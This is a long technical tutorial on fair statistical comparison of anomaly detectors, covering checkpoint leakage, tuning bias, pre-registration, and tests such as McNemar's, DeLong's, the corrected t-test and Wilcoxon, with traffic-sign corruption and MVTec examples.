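A detector's reported score depends on which checkpoint, or saved state from training, is evaluated. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, re-ran 12 detectors on nine datasets from UB-GOLD, a benchmark for finding unusual graphs such as odd molecules. The detectors train only on normal graphs, but the benchmark's code kept the checkpoint with the highest AUROC on the labelled test graphs. This raised the mean AUROC by 5.12 points compared with using the final checkpoint (95% interval 3.97 to 6.24). Eight of the 14 other code bases that Lu and Yan inspected also used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings.

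Choosing checkpoints on the test labels makes a comparison unfair even when it is done for every detector, because some detectors gain more from it than others. In Lu and Yan's comparison of 12 detectors, the average gain over final checkpoints ranged from 3.4 points for GraphDE to 9.7 for InfoGraph-IF. InfoGraph-IF scored higher than GraphCL-IF when checkpoints were chosen on the test labels (69.5 to 67.1), but lower with final checkpoints (59.8 to 63.1). However, no pair of detectors differed significantly under either rule after correction for multiple tests, and SIGNET and CVTGAD were the top two under both.

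Using test labels to choose a checkpoint can raise the score either because the chosen checkpoint really is better or because it was lucky on those test graphs. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their AUROCs have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 3 points better than it is. Lu and Yan shuffled the test labels so that no checkpoint could be systematically better than another, and picking the highest score still gained 3.80 points over the final checkpoint. This is an upper limit on the gain from luck, because they searched every checkpoint, while the benchmark's rule can stop early.

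To separate the two effects, they randomly split each test set in half 200 times, keeping the same share of anomalies in both halves. They chose a checkpoint on one half and measured its AUROC on the other. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 2.86 points (0.88 to 4.94). Luck on the reporting half cannot explain this gain, because that half played no part in the choice. Choosing the checkpoint on the reporting half added another 3.64 points (1.70 to 5.64), so about half of the total gain of 6.50 came from selecting and reporting on the same graphs. The total is higher than 5.12 mainly because smaller test sets are noisier. Most users could not get the other 2.86 points either, because they have no labelled anomalies for choosing a checkpoint.

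Readers can't correct published scores by subtracting a fixed amount, such as five points, because the gain varies by dataset. For OUTPOST, Hossain and colleagues found a gain of 4.5 to 8.0 points on three datasets whose "anomalies" were small ordinary classes relabeled as anomalies, but only 0.2 to 1.4 points on three datasets of real fraud.

The traffic-sign grid has a mild form of the same problem, because the Mahalanobis detector's accuracy, unlike Purview's, is measured at the threshold that works best on the test data. Random scores on 3,334 clean and 3,334 corrupted images would reach about 50.8% accuracy at their best threshold, or about 51.7% if each test fold held a fifth of the images. This advantage may partly explain Purview's 2.92-point deficit on the mildest dirty lens, where both detectors are close to chance.

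### Unequal tuning

An anomaly detector's performance can depend heavily on its settings. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites a tenfold difference in the performance of LOF, a standard detector, depending on how many neighbours it compares each input with. In the audit by Lu and Yan, OCGTL beats GLADC by 68.8 to 63.4 with the benchmark's tuned settings but loses by 60.1 to 64.2 with default settings. If a researcher tunes a new detector but runs its rival with default settings, the difference in their scores may come from the tuning.

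The usual remedy is to give every detector a comparable search over settings, using data outside the test set. *PaAno* (2026), which presents a detector for time series, tunes its baselines and the new detector with the same procedure on a separate tuning set. But a search can also select a setting that did well by chance. When Hossain and colleagues averaged three runs per setting, a new setting beat the default in four comparisons. They repeated three of those comparisons with ten runs each, and the new setting kept its advantage in only one. One of the chosen settings did worse than the default on test data in nine of the ten runs.

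Equal training budgets can still favor one detector. On one dataset, OUTPOST and a rival called DEMO scored almost the same after 200 epochs, but DEMO led by 1.8 points after 400. Copying a rival's published score can also make the comparison unfair. When Hossain and colleagues re-ran DEMO, it scored 6.6 points below its published AUROC on one dataset and 2.0 points above it on another.

### Perturbations the detector already knows

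Lee and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector separately for each adversarial attack and reported its best result. This favours the Mahalanobis detector, since a user who doesn't know which attack is coming can't tune for it. They also trained both Purview and the Mahalanobis detector on one attack, either BIM or PGD, and tested them on the others. The table gives Purview's AUROC minus the Mahalanobis detector's, in points, for the ResNet classifier.

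| Attack in the test | Trained on the same attack | Trained on BIM | Trained on PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | −6.50 | −9.77 | +7.36 |
| BIM | −3.81 | – | +21.45 |
| Carlini and Wagner | +4.28 | +8.33 | +17.83 |
| PGD | +19.84 | +33.89 | – |
| Iterative least-likely class | +6.07 | +13.62 | +4.18 |
| Semantic | +5.77 | −10.12 | −22.41 |
| AutoAttack | +3.32 | +12.00 | +0.78 |

Purview leads on the semantic attack but falls far behind when neither detector has trained on that attack. On BIM, the change favors Purview. Lee and colleagues report that Purview won 18 of 28 comparisons of this kind across two classifiers, but in four of the 28 the test attack was also the training attack. Without those four, Purview won 16 of 24.

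The traffic-sign grid resembles the first column of numbers. In each experiment, Purview's detection network trained on examples of the same corruption it was then tested on. Its average lead of 6.3 points and any wider claim about new corruption types therefore apply only to corruptions for which the user already has examples.

Detectors can also be trained on some of the test perturbations through augmentation, the random changes that researchers make to training images so that a model copes better with variety. He, Chen and Ho (2024), in *RIGID*, introduced a training-free detector of AI-generated images and compared it with trained detectors under noise, JPEG compression and blur. The trained detectors had been trained with compression and blur as augmentations. One detector's performance fell by only 3% under compression but by 13% under noise, which was not in its training. An average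 over the three corruptions would mix familiar perturbations with unfamiliar ones, in proportions that differ between detectors. Training-free detectors can have the same problem, because they often rely on a large pretrained vision model. *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that perturbations used to train such a model may have made it robust.

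Efe and Temizel dealt with this by training a second version of their detector without the zoom and brightness augmentations that overlapped with their tests. They based their conclusions about robustness on that version, even though the full version had a higher AUROC on unaltered images. The second version was still trained with blur and noise, which may have helped it.

Differences in file handling can also reveal an image's label to the detector. The original tests of DIRE, another detector, used JPEG files for real images and lossless PNG files for generated ones, which inflated its results, as He and colleagues explain. In a corruption grid, clean and corrupted images should go through the same resizing and saving steps.

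### Who chose the conditions, and when

In the traffic-sign grid, selections of conditions that would all look normal in a paper can give very different results. If a researcher had tested only three of the 12 types, at all five levels, Purview's average lead could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 12.5 points, depending on the types chosen. With only overexposure, snow and haze at levels 3 to 5, the Mahalanobis detector would have led by 2.6 points on average and won eight of the nine conditions.

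Authors who assemble their own tests for detectors of AI-generated images choose different perturbations. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) uses JPEG compression and Gaussian blur at three levels each. *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization* (2026) uses the same two types to assess robustness to "unknown perturbations", while *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) adds noise and cropping. A short list of familiar corruptions can miss a serious weakness. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), one commercial detector was right on 70% of blurred images and 83% of compressed ones, but on only 55.5% of images manipulated in a different way.

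A grid of perturbation types and levels is more convincing if someone else designed it before the new detector existed. Temel and colleagues published the 12 types and their levels in 2017, six years before Purview, and Lee and colleagues reported results for all 60 conditions. Lee and colleagues still chose the dataset, and they also chose the attacks and attack strengths for the adversarial tests.

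### Attackers who adapt

An average over a fixed list of attacks can mislead because an attacker, unlike fog, can adapt to the detector. This is true even for the attacks in the table above, which were computed to fool the classifier, not to evade either detector. After training on BIM, Purview averages 88.9% AUROC on the six other attacks, and the Mahalanobis detector averages 80.9%. Purview's eight-point lead disappears if an attacker can pick from those six, because the attacker would use the semantic attack against Purview, which scores 60.5% on it, and PGD against the Mahalanobis detector, which scores 61.0%.

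An adaptive attacker searches for a change that both fools the classifier and keeps the detector's score low. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports a test against such an attacker, in which the defence succeeds if the classifier is still right or the detector flags the image. With the detector's false-alarm rate at 5%, the defence succeeded 21 to 23% of the time when the detector worked alone. Adding another component raised this to about 93%, though a different adaptive attack might lower that figure.

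*Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attacks succeed, so that a weak attack isn't mistaken for a strong detector. A checklist from Carlini and colleagues (2019) also includes using varied attacks and checking that each has converged, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that testing at a single attack strength can confuse a failed attack with real robustness.

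Direct attacks give each detector its own altered copy of every image, so the researcher should give both attacks the same computing budget and pair the results by source image. *RAID* computed its images against a group of seven detectors and then reused them on others. This makes them harder than attacks on a classifier alone, but they aren't tailored to a new detector.

### What to fix in advance

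Many of these choices are defensible individually. The danger comes from making them after seeing which detector they favour. A plan for repeating the traffic-sign comparison could look like this:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric | Detection accuracy, with both thresholds set on validation images |
| Conditions | All 12 types at all five levels |
| Tuning budget | 20 settings per detector, compared on corruption types outside the grid |
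| Seeds | Ten separately trained classifiers, each shared by both detectors, with the mean reported |
| Main comparison | Average lead over the 12 type averages |
| Smallest difference that matters | 2 points, or four fewer errors per 100 clean and 100 corrupted images |

If the number of seeds isn't fixed in advance, researchers may stop when the result looks good, or report the best run. Lu and Yan found that reporting the best of three seeds instead of the mean raised AUROC by 2.57 points. With five paired runs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can't give a two-sided p value below 0.0625, so Hossain and colleagues settled on ten runs before they saw the additional results. Naming one main comparison removes much of the need to correct for multiple tests.

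The smallest difference that matters should come from the detector's intended use. Lu and Yan decided beforehand that one of their criteria required tuned settings to beat the defaults by at least 2.0 points. The measured gain was 1.53 points, with an interval of 0.64 to 2.42. The gain was distinguishable from zero but below 2.0, so they reported the criterion as unmet.

A plan is more credible if outsiders can check its date. Lu and Yan filed digital fingerprints of their files with OSF, a public registry. For every change, they recorded the date and the results available at the time. They had already seen pilot results for four detectors, so they reserved the other eight for one of their main tests. Hossain and colleagues recorded 40 predictions before the relevant runs, along with the outcome that would refute each one. They reported that 12 had failed.

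It is too late to do this for the existing traffic-sign grid. The interval for Purview's average lead, 2.6 to 10.0 points, lies entirely above the 2-point threshold in the table, but anyone who sets that threshold now already knows that the interval exceeds it.

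## Test two detectors within one condition

For rain at level 3, Purview's detection accuracy is 3.20 points higher than the Mahalanobis detector's. This difference depends partly on chance, because other test images would have given different accuracies, and so would detectors trained on other data or from other random starting values. Some of the tests below account only for the choice of test images, so their p values apply to the two trained detectors and not to the methods that produced them.

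### Score both detectors on the same inputs

If detectors A and B have measured accuracies *a* and *b*, the variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(a-b)=\operatorname{Var}(a)+\operatorname{Var}(b)-2\operatorname{Cov}(a,b).$$

The covariance is zero when the detectors are tested on separate images, but it is usually positive when they are tested on the same images, because a sign that is hard for one detector tends to be hard for the other. If each accuracy has a standard error of 2 points, the difference has a standard error of 2.8 points with separate images, but 1.5 points with shared images and a correlation of 0.7 between the two accuracies. Matching that precision with separate images would take more than three times as many images per detector.

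Both detectors should receive identical files. Rain, noise and dirt all have random components, so generating them separately for each detector loses some of the benefit of testing on the same images. It is safer to save each corrupted image once and give both detectors that copy.

The analysis has to use the pairing too. A test for the difference of two proportions treats the two accuracies as coming from separate images, so Raschka recommends a paired test when the detectors share a test set. Ignoring the pairing usually makes a test miss real differences. Dietterich (1998) found in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* that the two-proportion test can also reject true null hypotheses far too often, and advised researchers never to use it.

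### McNemar's test for yes-or-no decisions

McNemar's test applies when each detector has a threshold and either flags an image or passes it. Suppose two detectors judge 100 clean and 100 corrupted images, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A right** | 150 | 24 |
| **A wrong** | 10 | 16 |

Detector A is right on 174 images (87%) and B on 160 (80%). The test ignores the 166 images on which both are right or both are wrong. If the detectors have the same true accuracy, each of the other 34 images is equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a fair coin. The test measures how unusual a split of 24 to 10 would be. With *n*₁₀ for the images only A gets right and *n*₀₁ for those only B gets right, the statistic is

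$$\chi^2=\frac{(n_{10}-n_{01})^2}{n_{10}+n_{01}}=\frac{(24-10)^2}{34}=5.76.$$

Comparing this with a chi-squared distribution with 1 degree of freedom gives p = 0.016. That distribution is an approximation for large samples, as Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) explains. Calculating the coin-toss probability exactly, which is preferable when there are few disagreements, gives p = 0.024. The two-proportion test on the same data gives p = 0.06, so ignoring the pairing would change the conclusion here.

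The test cannot reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level with fewer than six disagreements. If there are five disagreements and all favour A, the two-sided p value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

McNemar's test assumes the images are independent, but in the traffic-sign grid each photograph appears twice, once clean and once corrupted, and signs from the same video sequence look alike. The test also compares plain accuracy, which equals detection accuracy only if there are as many clean images as corrupted ones. The researcher must also fix both detectors' thresholds without using the test images.

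The p value from McNemar's test doesn't account for how the detectors might have turned out if trained again. But when a method is impractical to train more than once, there may be no better option. Of the five tests Dietterich compared, only McNemar's had an acceptable false-rejection rate for methods run a single time.

### DeLong's test for two AUROCs

DeLong's test compares AUROCs computed on the same cases and needs no threshold. It comes from *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988). The test splits each AUROC into one component per image. An anomaly's component is the share of normal images that score lower. A normal image's component is the share of anomalies that score higher, and ties count as half in both.

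In the toy example used earlier to define AUROC, the normal images scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the anomalies scored 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The anomalies' components are 0.625, 0.75 and 1, and the normal images' components are 1, 1, 0.83 and 0.33. Both sets average 0.79, which is the AUROC, and the spread within each set shows how much the AUROC depends on the particular images. Dividing the variance of each set by its size and adding the results gives 0.037, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.19.

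To compare two detectors, the researcher calculates the components for both and subtracts them image by image. Let *s*ᵤ² be the variance of these differences over the *m* anomalies and *s*ᵥ² their variance over the *n* normal images. Then

$$z=\frac{\text{AUROC}_A-\text{AUROC}_B}{\sqrt{s_u^2/m+s_v^2/n}},$$

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level. Subtracting image by image is how the test takes the pairing into account. For detectors scored on different images, MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a software manual, simply adds the two separate variances.

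The formula is an approximation for large samples. Kang (2024), in *ROC class notes*, notes that it ignores a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/(*mn*). The omission hardly matters with thousands of images, but the approximation is doubtful with only a few. It fails when both detectors separate the classes perfectly, because every component is then 1 and the estimated variance is zero.

DeLong's test also treats the anomalies and the normal images as independent samples, but in a target design each anomaly is an altered copy of a normal image. If a photograph gets high scores both clean and corrupted, its corrupted version raises the AUROC and its clean version lowers it. These effects partly cancel, so DeLong's standard error is often somewhat too large for such data.

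### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap can preserve that structure. In a target design, the researcher resamples source photographs, keeping each one's clean and corrupted copies together with both detectors' scores for them. The middle 95% of the resulting AUROC differences is the 95% confidence interval. In a nuisance design, where the normal and anomalous items are different objects, the researcher resamples the two groups separately.

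Both detectors must use the same draw each time, or the benefit of pairing disappears. Images from one video sequence should stay together, which means drawing whole sequences instead of individual images.

The same procedure works for the false positive rate at 95% detection and for detection accuracy. If the metric uses the best threshold on the test data, the researcher must find that threshold again in every resample, because the best threshold varies from sample to sample.

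Krishnamachari warns that the bootstrap still assumes a representative sample. With four normal images, resampling can produce only 35 different combinations, all drawn from those same four images. If a detector has a perfect AUROC, it stays perfect in every resample, so the bootstrap estimate of its uncertainty is zero.

### Repeated training runs

A claim about a method, rather than one trained copy of it, has to allow for differences between training runs, which can be much larger for some methods than for others. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retrained a factory-defect detector that condenses each image into a few "prototypes" of its normal appearance and looks for regions that don't fit them. On MVTec AD, a standard collection of product photographs, the standard deviation of the AUROC over five runs was 0.03 points with the prototypes and 0.65 points without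 them. A single run therefore gives a good estimate of the first version's AUROC but could easily be off by half a point for the second.

With several runs, the simplest analysis takes one paired difference per run and applies a t-test to those differences.

That test covers only training variation if every run uses the same test images. For *R* runs, the full variance is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)\approx\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{R}+\sigma_{\text{images}}^2.$$

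Suppose training contributes a standard deviation of 1 point and the choice of images contributes 1.5 points. The standard error is 1.8 points with one run and 1.53 with ten, and adding more runs cannot bring it below 1.5. The t-test over ten runs includes only the variation from training, so it could give a standard error of about 0.3. A researcher can account for both sources by resampling the runs and the images together in one bootstrap.

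### The corrected t-test for cross-validation

Lee and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which varies both the training data and the test data. They divided the data into five equal parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated until each part had been the test set once. They did this twice with different random divisions, so each condition has ten paired differences.

An ordinary t-test treats those ten differences as independent. But any two training sets from the same division share three of their four parts, and training sets from different divisions share 80% of their images on average. If the data happen to include images that help Purview learn, most of the ten training sets will contain them. All ten differences then shift in the same direction, while the spread between them stays small.

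The design effect from earlier shows how much this matters. For *J* differences with variance *σ*² and correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is *σ*²[1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*]/*J*. Correlated values also lie closer together, so their sample variance *s*² estimates only (1 − *ρ*)*σ*². Putting these together gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\left(\frac1J+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)s^2.$$

The correlation is unknown and hard to estimate. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed using the share of the data in each test set. With *n*₁ training and *n*₂ test images, that makes *ρ* equal to *n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), and the second term becomes *n*₂/*n*₁. For *k* folds repeated *r* times, the statistic that Lee and colleagues used is

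$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\dfrac{1}{kr}+\dfrac{n_2}{n_1}\right)s^2}}.$$

With *k* = 5 and *r* = 2, 1/(*kr*) is 0.10 and *n*₂/*n*₁ is 1/4. The correction raises the variance factor from 0.10 to 0.35, which multiplies the standard error by √3.5, or about 1.87. With nine degrees of freedom, *t* must exceed 2.26 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the average difference must be at least 1.34 times the standard deviation of the ten differences, compared with 0.72 times in the ordinary test.

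Lee and colleagues don't report the standard deviation of the ten differences behind the 3.20-point lead for rain. If it were 3 points, the ordinary test would give *t* = 3.37 and p = 0.008, while the corrected test would give *t* = 1.80 and p = 0.11.

Repeating the cross-validation more often helps only a little. A hundred repeats would shrink the first term to 0.002, but the second term would stay at 0.25. Without the correction, a researcher could make almost any difference significant by repeating the procedure enough times.

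Nadeau and Bengio tried the correction in a simulation. They drew 500 sets of 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset of 20,000 and compared two classifiers, using tests that should reject a true null hypothesis 10% of the time. They called the uncorrected test's rejection rate "ridiculously high". The corrected test, in its usual setting, had a rejection rate close to 10% or slightly below.

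The correction is still approximate. Its value for *ρ* assumes that a detector's error on an image depends on the image and the size of the training set, but not on which training images the detector saw. When this assumption fails, the test can be too strict or too lenient. The test also doesn't account for chance effects from the single ResNet used for the traffic-sign grid.

Dietterich recommended a different procedure for methods that are fast enough to train ten times. It splits the data in half five times, trains on each half and tests on the other. The training sets within a split don't overlap, but each detector trains on only half the data. The original statistic's numerator also uses only one of the ten differences between the detectors, chosen arbitrarily. Stata describes a later version, the combined F test, that uses all ten. In Nadeau and Bengio's simulation, Dietterich's procedure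 had the least power of the tests compared.

Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, also asked whether a test would give the same result if the researcher split the same data differently. Demšar (2006) reports in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that they found Dietterich's procedure unsatisfactory on this measure and preferred the corrected t-test. Lee and colleagues took the version of the corrected t-test for repeated cross-validation from Bouckaert and Frank.

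A result that only just reaches significance could easily fail to replicate under any of these tests. Berrar (2024) found that p values slightly below 0.05 are "barely more informative than the flip of a coin" about whether a significant result will replicate. This is because, if the true difference is only just large enough to reach significance, an identical experiment has about an even chance of missing the threshold. Differences were significant in 37 of the 60 traffic-sign conditions under the corrected test, before any adjustment for running so many tests.

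### When the metric reaches its ceiling

A metric is saturated when both detectors score so close to the maximum that their scores can barely differ. INP-Former, the prototype-based detector, reached an AUROC of 100.0% on eight of the 15 product categories in MVTec AD, so no other detector can beat it on this metric in those categories.

Lee and colleagues switched to detection accuracy after seeing that many of their AUROCs were saturated, especially on CIFAR-10-C. The gaps then look larger, which a simple model can explain. In this model, normal and anomalous scores both follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and the distance between their means is measured in standard deviations.

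| Distance between averages | AUROC | Best detection accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 99.4% |

Improving the distance from 3 to 4 adds 1.5 points of AUROC but 4.4 points of detection accuracy. The larger gain is easier to see in a table but isn't stronger evidence, because chance error is also larger on the accuracy scale. In this model, detecting the same improvement takes fewer images with AUROC, because accuracy discards information by counting an image just above the threshold the same as one far above it.

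Detection accuracy also depends on both how well a detector ranks the images and where its threshold lies. A detector that scored every clean image 0.6 and every corrupted one 0.9 would have a perfect AUROC, but its accuracy at Purview's fixed threshold of 0.5 would be 50%. And accuracy gives false alarms and missed anomalies equal weight, which may not suit a user who can tolerate very few false alarms.

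Krishnamachari advises researchers to choose a primary metric before the experiment and not to change it after seeing results. Lee and colleagues had a good reason to change metrics, but their corruption tables give only accuracies, so readers can't check whether the same detector has the higher AUROC. Using the t-test did not require switching to accuracy, because the test needs only one number per fold, which could have been an AUROC. However, Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for averages over single test examples, and AUROC is an average over pairs of examples.

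Detection accuracy also has a ceiling. The Mahalanobis detector scores 100% on haze at levels 3 to 5, so Purview could at best have tied it there.

Harder data or a stricter metric can leave more room for scores to differ. INP-Former's AUROC fell from 99.7% to 63.4% on MVTec AD 2, a newer dataset designed because scores on the older one were close to the maximum. Liang and Osorio Rivera also measured how precisely the detector outlines defects, first at false positive rates up to 30% and then only up to 5%. The stricter limit widened the gap between the best and worst of seven settings from 5.4 to 9.6 points but barely changed their ranking.

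### When a condition has too few images

MVTec AD 2 photographs each product under several kinds of lighting. Liang and Osorio Rivera split their results by product category and lighting, which left 15 anomalous and between 4 and 12 normal images in each condition. A common approximation by Hanley and McNeil gives the standard error of an AUROC *A* from *m* anomalies and *n* normal images:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(m-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mn}},$$

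with *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). Here *Q*₁ approximates the probability that two random anomalies both score higher than one normal image, and *Q*₂ the probability that one anomaly scores higher than two normal images. For *A* = 0.8, *m* = 15 and *n* = 8,

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.16+14\times0.0267+7\times0.0711}{120}}\approx0.093.$$

The 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98, so the detector could be anything from weak to excellent. The standard error is 0.11 with four normal images and still 0.086 with 12. With the 3,334 clean and 3,334 corrupted images in a traffic-sign condition, the standard error would fall to about 0.005 if all the images were independent.

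A test needs roughly 1,900 normal and 1,900 anomalous images to have 80% power to detect a true difference of 2 AUROC points between two detectors. This assumes that their AUROCs are near 0.8 and have a correlation of 0.5.

The sheet-metal category has only four normal images under each kind of lighting. The next table compares two versions of INP-Former, one with a single prototype per image and one with six. Each was trained once.

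| Lighting | AUROC, one prototype | AUROC, six prototypes | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Regular | 73.3 | 41.7 | +31.7 |
| Overexposed | 73.3 | 43.3 | +30.0 |
| Underexposed | 75.0 | 46.7 | +28.3 |
| Shift 1 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 0.0 |
| Shift 2 | 60.0 | 65.0 | −5.0 |
| Shift 3 | 53.3 | 56.7 | −3.3 |

Under regular lighting, the single-prototype version leads by almost 32 points. Each AUROC is based on only 60 pairs of normal and anomalous images. Each of the four normal images appears in 15 of those pairs, so changing one normal image's score could move the AUROC by up to 25 points. If the two AUROCs were uncorrelated, the difference would have a standard error of about 21 points and a p value of about 0.14. With a correlation of 0.5, the p value would be about 0.04. Determining which p value is closer would require the individual image scores, and even then the large-sample formulas would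 be unreliable with so few normal images.

The same scenes recur under each lighting, so one oddly scored piece of metal could produce the similar leads in all of the first three rows. The second and third leads are therefore not independent replications of the first.

A small condition can also determine which detector has the higher overall average. Under regular lighting, the single-prototype version's mean AUROC across all eight categories is 1.4 points higher than the six-prototype version's. Without sheet metal, the six-prototype version's mean is 2.9 points higher.

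## Test two detectors across all conditions

A test within one condition cannot show whether Purview leads across corruptions in general. Testing that broader claim requires combining the conditions, with one number for each independent unit. The unit here is the perturbation type, so the tests below use the 12 averages over severity levels, one for each type. The table ranks them by absolute value.

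| Rank | Perturbation type | Purview's average lead |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Snow | −0.18 |
| 2 | Exposure | −0.98 |
| 3 | Haze | +3.30 |
| 4 | Lens blur | +4.19 |
| 5 | Gaussian blur | +4.90 |
| 6 | Rain | +6.32 |
| 7 | Decolorization | +6.42 |
| 8 | Darkening | +7.04 |
| 9 | Dirty lens | +7.04 |
| 10 | Shadow | +7.32 |
| 11 | Noise | +8.08 |
| 12 | Codec error | +22.17 |

If the detectors were equally good, each type's average difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, and the 12 types would have 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely patterns of plus and minus signs. The sign test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and the sign-flip test all count how many of these patterns are at least as lopsided as the observed one. The sign test weights every type equally, the Wilcoxon test weights each type by the rank of its absolute difference, and the sign-flip test weights each type by the absolute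 difference itself.

### The sign test

Purview has a positive average on ten of the 12 types. There are 66 patterns with exactly ten plus signs, 12 with eleven and one with twelve. Doubling the total, to include patterns that favour the Mahalanobis detector just as strongly, gives

$$p=\frac{2\,(66+12+1)}{4096}=0.039.$$

This tests whether one detector leads on more than half of all perturbation types, or equivalently whether the median difference is zero. The types must be independent, but the test assumes nothing about the sizes of the differences, so it works even when a one-point difference means different things on different types.

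It also ignores the size of each difference, so the p value would still be 0.039 if Purview's two deficits were its largest differences instead of its smallest. Using so little information makes the result fragile. Merging the two related blurs into one type leaves nine positive averages out of 11 and raises the p value to 0.065, as does leaving out codec errors.

Researchers often look up the number of wins needed for significance in Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, which gives critical values for 5 to 25 datasets. The table is labeled "two-tailed", but its values are for a one-tailed test. For example, it lists 11 wins out of 14 as significant at the 0.05 level, although the two-sided p value is 0.057.

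### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon test adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately, and the smaller sum is the test statistic *T*. Purview's deficits have ranks 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The positive ranks add up to 75, so *T* is 3.

Only five patterns have negative ranks that sum to 3 or less: no minus signs, a minus on rank 1, 2 or 3 alone, and minuses on ranks 1 and 2 together. The exact two-sided p value is therefore 10/4,096, or 0.0024. If the two deficits had ranks 11 and 12 instead, the p value would be 0.23.

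For larger samples, researchers usually replace the exact count with a normal approximation,

$$z=\frac{T-\tfrac14 n(n+1)}{\sqrt{\tfrac1{24}n(n+1)(2n+1)}}.$$

With *n* = 12 and *T* = 3, the normal approximation gives *z* = −2.82 and p = 0.0047, about twice the exact p-value. A computer can calculate the exact value almost instantly for a corruption grid, so there is little reason to approximate.

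The test assumes that the types are independent and that their differences are spread symmetrically around a centre, which is zero under the null hypothesis. It also estimates the typical lead as the median of the average differences for all pairs of types, including each type paired with itself. On this grid the estimate is 5.7 points, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 7.7. The upper end is well below the t-test's 10.0 because codec errors affect ranks less than they affect the mean.

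Rounding can create ties. Darkening and dirty lens both average +7.04 to two decimals, but their unrounded averages are 7.036 and 7.044. This tie is harmless because both differences are positive, but a tie in absolute size between a positive and a negative difference can change the result. For differences of exactly zero, Demšar splits the ranks evenly between the two sums, while other versions of the test drop those differences, so a paper should state which rule it used.

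### The sign-flip permutation test

The sign-flip test uses the actual sizes of the 12 differences. It calculates their mean under every possible pattern of signs and counts the means that are at least as far from zero as the observed 6.30. Only three patterns give Purview a higher mean, those in which the snow difference, the exposure difference or both become positive. Adding the observed pattern makes four, and reversing all the signs in each gives four more, so the p value is 8/4,096, or 0.0020.

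A grid with 19 types has about half a million patterns, which a computer can list in full. With 30 types there are over a billion, so researchers draw perhaps 10,000 at random. They should count the observed pattern too, so that the p value can't be zero.

The null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, and they need not be normally distributed. *Randomization Inference* (2024) sets out the general theory, which allows the symmetry to be approximate as long as it improves as the sample grows, but this gives little assurance with only 12 types. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) covers related observations that form clusters. The test then flips all the signs in a cluster together, but with a small, fixed number of clusters the errors must still be symmetric around zero.

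On a corruption grid, this means all five levels of a type must change sign together, not one by one.

### The paired t-test

The earlier t-test on the 12 averages gave a t statistic of 3.8 and a p value of 0.003. Like the sign-flip test, it tests whether the mean difference is zero, but it assumes the mean is roughly normally distributed instead of listing sign patterns.

| Test | What has to be zero under the null hypothesis | Assumption besides independent types | p value |
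|---|---|---|---:|
| Sign | Median difference | None about sizes | 0.039 |
| Wilcoxon | Centre of the differences | Symmetry | 0.0024 |
| Sign-flip | Mean difference | Symmetry | 0.0020 |
| Paired t | Mean difference | Roughly normal mean | 0.003 |

All four tests reject the null hypothesis here. When they disagree, a researcher who reports only the lowest p value will reject true null hypotheses too often, so the experiment plan should name one test.

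### The case for Wilcoxon

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test for comparing two classifiers over many datasets, and many machine learning researchers have followed him. He has three objections to the t-test. It treats a one-point gain as equally valuable on every dataset. It requires the differences between the classifiers' scores to be normally distributed unless there are at least about 30 datasets, and tests for normality are too weak to detect a problem in smaller samples. Outliers also inflate the standard error.

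The traffic-sign grid illustrates the last objection. Suppose Purview had led by 40 points on codec errors instead of 22. That would hardly be a reason to doubt its overall lead, yet the t statistic would fall from 3.8 to 2.6, and the p value would rise from 0.003 to 0.03. The Wilcoxon p value would stay at 0.0024, because the difference on codec errors already has the highest rank.

Demšar also compared the tests in practice by applying them to pairs of common classifiers. For each comparison, he drew ten datasets from a collection of 40, a thousand times. The Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis more often than the t-test in almost all cases, and the sign test was much weaker than either. The t-test should be more powerful than the Wilcoxon test when the t-test's assumptions hold, so he concluded that those assumptions often fail in machine learning.

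This is only indirect evidence, because a test can also reject more often by making more false rejections. Demšar did not try to measure false rejections. He argued that the tests define a difference between classifiers in different ways, so there is no single correct answer to check them against.

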